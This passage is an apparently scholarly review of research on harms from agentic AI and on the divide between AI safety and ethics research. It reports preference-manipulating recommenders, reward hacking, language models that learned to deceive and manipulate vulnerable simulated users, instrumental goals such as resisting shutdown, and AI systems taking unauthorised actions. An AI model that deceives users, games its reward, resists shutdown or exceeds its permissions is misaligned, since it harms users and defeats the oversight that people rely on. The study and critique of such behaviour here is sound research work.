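Agency has a clearer role in recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media and streaming services. Chan and colleagues mention worse mental health, political polarisation and the spread of fake news as possible harms. They note that the evidence is mixed and that many of these harms involve no algorithm trained to act over long periods. They are more worried about systems that do plan ahead, because such a system can do better by changing its users' tastes to ones that are easier to satisfy.

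Suppose a video service has thousands of clips about one celebrity and few about local history. A system that maximises the next click will show history clips to someone who likes history, but one that maximises viewing over several months may get more viewing by gradually turning that person into a fan of the celebrity.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested this idea on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They compared a short-sighted recommender with one that used reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement. Both pushed users' preferences towards a single point, but the long-term system did so more. They then scored each system by how well its recommendations would have suited users whose preferences had developed without its influence, and the long-term system scored 35% worse than the short-sighted one. A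 third system, penalised for shifting preferences, scored better than both and still generated engagement.

This experiment is the most direct test of the link between agency and harm, because the simulated users stayed the same while the planning horizon changed. The problem occurred even without planning, but planning made it worse. The experiment depends on assumptions about how people's tastes change, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence occurs in practice.

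Later field experiments have measured some effects on real people. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more and moved towards conservative positions. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party allegiance and their hostility to the other party did not change significantly.

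Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on political attitudes, even though that part of the experiment had about three times as many participants. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference partly to users continuing to follow conservative activists they had started following under the algorithm. Whether the shift is harmful depends on one's politics. But the asymmetry supports the paper's claim that a recommender's effects can be hard to reverse, and it suggests that researchers can miss an effect if they test only turning the algorithm off.

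The X experiment compared an algorithmic feed with a chronological one, so it cannot show whether long-term planning mattered. Popularity, scale and ordinary ranking might be enough to explain its results. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes another mechanism. A platform ran a temporary moderation campaign meant to promote social good. Its recommender learned from what users did during the campaign, and engagement stayed higher after it ended. This required learning from feedback but not long-term planning.

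### Collective disempowerment

A community can also lose some of its ability to govern itself. Chan and colleagues call this collective disempowerment and describe two ways it could happen.

One harm the paper names is the passing of power from humans in general to algorithmic systems. A government might deliberately hand over tax policy, or many organisations might each delegate a little more to save money, though no single decision looks dangerous. Taking the power back could be difficult, because people might not understand why a system had made a long series of decisions even if they could explain each one. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that political authority needs to be explained publicly in this way, since people cannot meaningfully consent to decisions whose reasons they do not know.

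Chan and colleagues also expect agentic systems to concentrate power in what the sociologists Jenna Burrell and Marion Fourcade call the "coding elite", a loose group of software developers, technology executives, investors and computer science professors. They expect this because large companies produce most large-scale machine-learning results, and because agentic systems could take over tasks that algorithms could not previously do, such as running a business.

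Handing decisions to algorithmic systems gives developers more power if they can reliably direct those systems, but otherwise even the coding elite loses power. The concentration of AI research in industry was already measurable in 2023, but the loss of power by all humans was, and largely remains, a prediction based on incentives.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop that prediction most fully in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which David Krueger, one of Chan's coauthors, also worked on. They start by observing that governments and markets serve people partly because they depend on them. Workers can strike, consumers can spend their wages elsewhere, and a state funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive. If AI does most of the work, that dependence weakens. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens.

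The changes could reinforce each other. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers could use the money to influence laws and public opinion, making it easier to replace more workers. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people remain wealthy but lose influence over the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to afford necessities. Kulveit's group thinks the process could end in human extinction, but Chan and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on that conclusion.

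They also disagree with the usual safety view about what would prevent it. They argue that even AI systems that did exactly what their designers intended would not be enough, because each company would still have a reason to replace its own workers. This concern with institutions and incentives is similar to that of FATE researchers. Their argument is weakest in assuming that AI can replace people across nearly the whole economy. They note that labour's share of American income had stayed at around 60% for over a century, despite many waves of automation. They answer that those technologies replaced particular tasks, while AI could compete with people at almost all mental work.

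Agency matters more to this harm than it does to rents. When a system needs only a goal, a person no longer has the job and the veto that came with specifying and checking every step. Competition gives people a reason to use such a system.

The possibility is now also discussed outside academic papers. In November 2026, Axios reported that AI leaders disagreed over whether people should cede decisions to AI. That debate is mainly about transferring power deliberately. Gradual delegation is harder to debate because people may never be asked to decide on it.

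### Reward hacking and instrumental goals

Chan and colleagues end with behaviour, such as reward hacking, that could cause harms nobody has identified yet. In reward hacking, a system scores well on the measure used to train it without doing what its designers wanted. Their example is a system trained to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. It left the course and drove in circles forever, collecting points without finishing the race.

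Agency explains this failure well. If programmers had specified the boat's route, it would have raced dully but not driven in circles. The failure required both a numerical goal and the freedom to choose how to reach it. More capable systems can be more prone to this failure because they are better at finding flaws in the measure. Chan and colleagues cite research in which larger models or longer training produced sudden increases in reward hacking. They worry that companies in finance or health care would deploy such systems anyway if the harm fell on other people.

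Since then, researchers have found reward hacking in systems that talk to people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models to get positive feedback, such as a thumbs up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

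This should interest both fields because the flaw, a badly chosen reward, is a standard safety problem, while the harm falls on a small vulnerable group and would be hidden by an average, as in *Gender Shades*. The users were simulated, so the experiment shows that training can produce this behaviour, but not how often it does so in commercial products.

The other behaviour is the pursuit of convergent instrumental goals, which are aims that help with almost any other aim. Getting money is one, since money is useful whether someone wants to cure a disease or win an election. Staying switched on is another. A system could therefore try to gain resources or avoid shutdown without being asked to, because doing so would help with its task.

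The paper's evidence for this comes from Perez and colleagues (2022), who found that more reinforcement learning could make a language model more likely to express such goals, including gaining wealth and persuading its operator not to shut it off. Chan and colleagues warn against overstating the result, because expressing a goal is different from pursuing it. They reason that reinforcement learning plausibly makes a model more agentic, but it also changes what a model says about itself, and the experiment does not separate these effects.

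Evidence about actions is more relevant. Williams and Carroll observed models using manipulation to get a reward, and influence over people is useful for many goals. But they had trained the models on that reward directly, so the result does not show a general drive for power. In the recent security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic that Fourie discusses, AI systems took real unauthorised actions, but even these are ambiguous, since a system may exceed its permissions just to finish its task. To show a convergent instrumental goal, researchers would need to find the same system seeking resources or avoiding shutdown across many unrelated tasks, without training that rewarded it for doing so.

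## How the paper was taken up, and whether the two fields have come closer

Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, showed 92 citations of "Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems" in April 2026. Citations are the main evidence of the paper's reception, since reviews and direct replies are scarce. Two safety organisations publicised it. In May 2023, CHAI summarised the paper's answer to whether AI systems are "just another tool" as "not when we give them agency". The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, where one of the authors worked, lists the paper on its website.

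Dung, the AI Agent Index and others have used the paper's definition. In FATE research, Mitchell and colleagues cited its argument for anticipating risks.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) made more practical use of the paper in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, for which they interviewed 17 experienced software developers about how they supervise coding agents. They cited the paper's warning about reward hacking, which they describe as producing right outputs for wrong reasons. This differs slightly from the boat-race example, where the result itself was wrong, but both imply that a supervisor has to check the result and how the system reached it.

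The interviews suggest that this is hard. Developers set limits before an agent started, planned the work with it, watched it and reviewed what it produced. But they found generated code difficult to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. Relying on tests in this way leaves room for reward hacking, in which a system learns to pass the tests without solving the problem. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so the study can't show how common the habit is.

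### What became of the remedies

Chan and colleagues called their discussion of remedies preliminary. They first proposed studying agentic systems before deployment. Auditors usually examine systems already in use, which may be too late for harms that develop slowly. Researchers could instead run small experiments and simulations. Finding a harm would be a reason to investigate further, but finding none would not show that the system was safe. Developers could also publish reward reports, which document what a system appears to be optimising.

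Researchers have since done some of this work. In an experiment by Williams and Carroll, for example, language models learned to manipulate simulated users. Carroll also co-wrote the 2023 paper.

Chan and colleagues also wanted ways to measure agency, so that researchers could find out when it causes harm. The scales published since 2023 measure agency, but they are only useful for studying harm if someone also records how the graded systems affect people.

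The paper's regulatory proposals have had more mixed results. One was to limit computing power, to slow the growth of agency and give people time to prepare. Regulators would have to track who was using how much, and Chan and colleagues acknowledged that this posed serious privacy risks. Lawmakers have adopted computing thresholds, but they use them to decide which developers have extra duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and its developer must then assess and reduce the risks. California's 2025 law on the largest models uses a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. Neither law stops a developer from training a model above the threshold.

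Another proposal was to bar systems above some level of agency from consequential sectors such as energy, the military, finance, health care and criminal justice. Neither law does this. The AI Act's definition of an AI system mentions "varying levels of autonomy", and a model's autonomy is one factor the European Commission can consider when deciding whether the model poses systemic risk. For most other systems, the Act's duties depend on the system's intended purpose. California's AB 316 addresses autonomy only after harm has occurred, by removing one defence in court. None of these laws depends on agency in the paper's sense.

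Regulators have practical reasons to prefer computing power to agency as a measure. A developer can count training operations before a model is finished, but there is no agreed overall score for agency. The same model can also have little agency as a chatbot and a great deal once a company gives it tools and a bank account. This makes computing power a poor substitute for agency, since a small model with permission to make payments can do more without supervision than a much larger one that only answers questions.

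The AI Act addresses directness of impact more clearly, by requiring human oversight of high-risk systems. Dhanorkar and colleagues object that such rules assume oversight is feasible but don't specify what it looks like in practice. If experienced programmers struggle to review an agent's work, a hospital administrator will probably find it at least as hard.

Chan and colleagues also cited Andrew Tutt's 2017 proposal for an "FDA for algorithms", a regulator that would examine each system before allowing its use, as the American drug regulator does with medicines. The AI Act requires an assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market, but in many cases the company that built the system carries it out, while a drug company needs the regulator's approval.

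### Visibility into AI Agents

The most direct sequel is *Visibility into AI Agents*, which Chan, Nitarshan Rajkumar, David Krueger and nine others presented at FAccT in 2024. Regulators and researchers cannot manage the risks of agents if they don't know where, why, how and by whom agents are being used. Chan and his new coauthors call this information visibility, and they assess three ways to increase it:

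- Agent identifiers tell the people and systems that deal with an agent that it is one, and can include details such as who is responsible for it.
- Real-time monitoring checks an agent's activity as it happens, so that someone can intervene.
- Activity logs record what an agent received and did, so that someone can investigate afterwards.

In the earlier example, an assistant buys a plane ticket to Japan when its user wants supplies for a cheesecake. With an identifier, the airline would know that software was making the purchase and could ask the user to confirm it. Monitoring might catch a payment far larger than the price of groceries. A log would help establish whether the model, the company that deployed it or the user's instructions were at fault.

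These measures have drawbacks. Logs of a personal assistant's activity could reveal a great deal about its user. If a few large companies did the monitoring, they would gain even more power, a concern raised in the 2023 paper. Someone who runs an agent on their own computer could also avoid much of the monitoring, so the measures may depend on the companies that supply computing power and online services. Dhanorkar and colleagues, who also cite the paper, add that more information means more work for those who have to read it.

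The proposals in *Visibility into AI Agents* are easier to act on than a threshold of agency, because a company can keep logs without anyone agreeing on how agentic its product is. They are also somewhat less ambitious than the 2023 paper, which was meant to prevent some uses of agents, whereas identifiers and logs help people respond to harm from agents already in use.

### Who writes with whom

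Two studies have tried to measure how far apart the fields are. Roytburg and Miller, who looked at co-authorship, collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at conferences on machine learning, language processing, AI ethics and AI security. They kept papers that matched at least one of 216 safety or ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant ones, leaving 6,442. They scored each paper by the share of its matching keywords that came from the safety list, and scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers.

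The study's main finding is that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field. Random mixing between two fields of equal size would give about half, so the divide looks deep. However, 51% of authors with two or more papers count as mixed because their work matches keywords from both lists, and the calculation doesn't seem to account for them.

Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations are with other safety researchers, and that the equivalent figure for ethics is 68.2%. If 100 collaborations cross between the fields, these percentages imply about 277 collaborations within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 out of 591, or 83.1%, stay within one field. The published percentages fit together exactly when every author is on one side or the other, which suggests that the calculation assigned the mixed authors to a side.

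The method also creates some of the separation it measures. Authors are scored by their papers, so co-authors tend to get similar scores. A purely safety author and a purely ethics author cannot have written a paper together, because that paper would have made at least one of them mixed. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels among authors, but this doesn't correct the problem, because shuffling breaks the connection between authors' labels and their joint papers.

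The keywords are also debatable. The safety list includes "agentic AI", "interpretability" and "explainability", although FATE researchers have studied explanations for years. A FATE paper about the harms of agentic AI would look partly like safety research because of its vocabulary.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the fields depends on very few people. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers, and found that 58.0% of these chains passed through the best-connected 1% of authors. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few researchers having many co-authors, whatever their field. Removing the 100 best-connected authors reduced the top 1%'s share to zero with both the real and the shuffled labels.

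Their evidence on distance is more convincing, though it shows a smaller gap. Among pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9% are connected within five steps of co-authorship, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are that close, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a randomly chosen safety researcher than of a randomly chosen colleague in ethics. FATE seems too loosely connected to be described as a tight camp.

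The study leaves out journals and preprints, and safety researchers publish many preprints. Co-authorship also can't show whether people read each other's work.

### Who engages with whom

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined what papers say about the other field. Their ethics collection contains all 1,775 papers from FAccT and AIES up to July 2025. Their 1,780 safety papers come from an earlier collection of peer-reviewed work, 35 organisations and individual researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, graded each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement, meaning how directly it addresses the other field's positions, and on integration, meaning how far it combines the two fields' concerns. Grades of 3 and 4 count as high. The two grades give four categories:

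| Category | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Of the papers with an available full text, 95.4% are disengaged. Most papers never refer to the other field (75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers). Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, while safety papers are more likely to combine the fields' concerns.

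These figures show that explicit discussion between the fields is rare, but they don't show hostility. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to address the tensions, but their test detects only whether a paper addresses them. Someone who proves a theorem about fair rankings may have no reason to mention loss of control. The study also doesn't compare the two fields with other neighbouring fields, so it is hard to say whether 95.4% is unusual.

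The grading is fairly uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the 172 papers that the model first put in one of the three rare categories, and 100 of the disengaged ones. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their grades agreed with the model's at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. These figures rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their own grades where they found those reasons convincing, so the higher figures don't measure agreement between independent judges. The sample of 100 is also small. Even if it had contained no mistakes, about 3% of the disengaged papers could plausibly be in the wrong category. That would be around 100 papers, more than all those classed as bridging.

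"Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems" is also hard to classify. It belongs to the ethics collection because it appeared at FAccT, but two of the 35 organisations that supplied the safety collection, CHAI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, also list it. Under the grading instructions, using the other field's topics does not count as engagement. The paper discusses reward hacking and instrumental goals at length but hardly discusses AI safety as a field, so it would probably score low on engagement and count as disengaged or coexisting, even though it brought problems that safety researchers study to a FATE audience.

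A similar overlap in authorship affects one of the study's examples of common ground. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh pair a safety concern, that making each system safe does not make a group of them safe, with an ethics concern, that agents built from the same components may fail in the same way. They quote the first from a 2024 survey of open problems in language-model safety and the second from *Visibility into AI Agents*. Chan and Krueger co-wrote both papers. The example shows that ideas move between the two literatures, but this is partly because the same people write in both.

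Some evidence suggests that the fields are becoming more alike. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the language of titles and abstracts year by year and found that it was growing more similar, with safety papers moving towards ethics papers more than the reverse. They warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more uniform, so the similarity is weak evidence of a change in ideas. Neither study shows that the 2023 paper caused any convergence.

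### What kind of bridge, and whether to build one

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish between bridging communities, by connecting researchers and their institutions, and bridging worldviews, by reconciling their moral and political commitments. Researchers can also work on questions that both fields need answered. The 2023 paper mainly takes this third approach, although its mixed group of authors also connected the communities on a small scale.

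Others have tried to connect the communities more directly, for example through a workshop at Stanford in November 2023. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI now gives them a shared conference, but Roytburg and Miller note that its call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They want the conference to have joint sessions and reviewers from both fields.

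The two fields have good reasons to stay partly separate. Fields with different assumptions look for different things, and a merged field might settle too early on one set of questions. A merger could also give the better-funded side more say over the research agenda, since the two fields have different funders. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that people can invoke the other community's concerns as cover without changing what they do.

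Confrontation can also improve research. One of their examples of confrontation is the argument by Raji and colleagues that people who fear losing control of AI assume a competence that deployed systems often lack. This was among the hardest objections Chan and colleagues had to answer, and a researcher mainly trying to find common ground might not have raised it.

These arguments are stronger against merging communities or worldviews than against working on shared problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that shared work is concentrated on values and governance. About a third of the 59 bridging papers deal with moral reasoning in AI, compared with a tenth of the disengaged ones. None of the bridging papers deals with making models robust against attack or unfamiliar inputs, which about a fifth of the disengaged papers address.

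Technical safeguards would be a useful subject for joint work because they can conflict. For example, some methods for reducing toxic language in models have made them more biased against marginalised groups. An engineer who measures only toxicity would record an improvement, so someone also has to measure the effect on each group. Researchers from the two fields could run these tests on the same model and still publish at different conferences.
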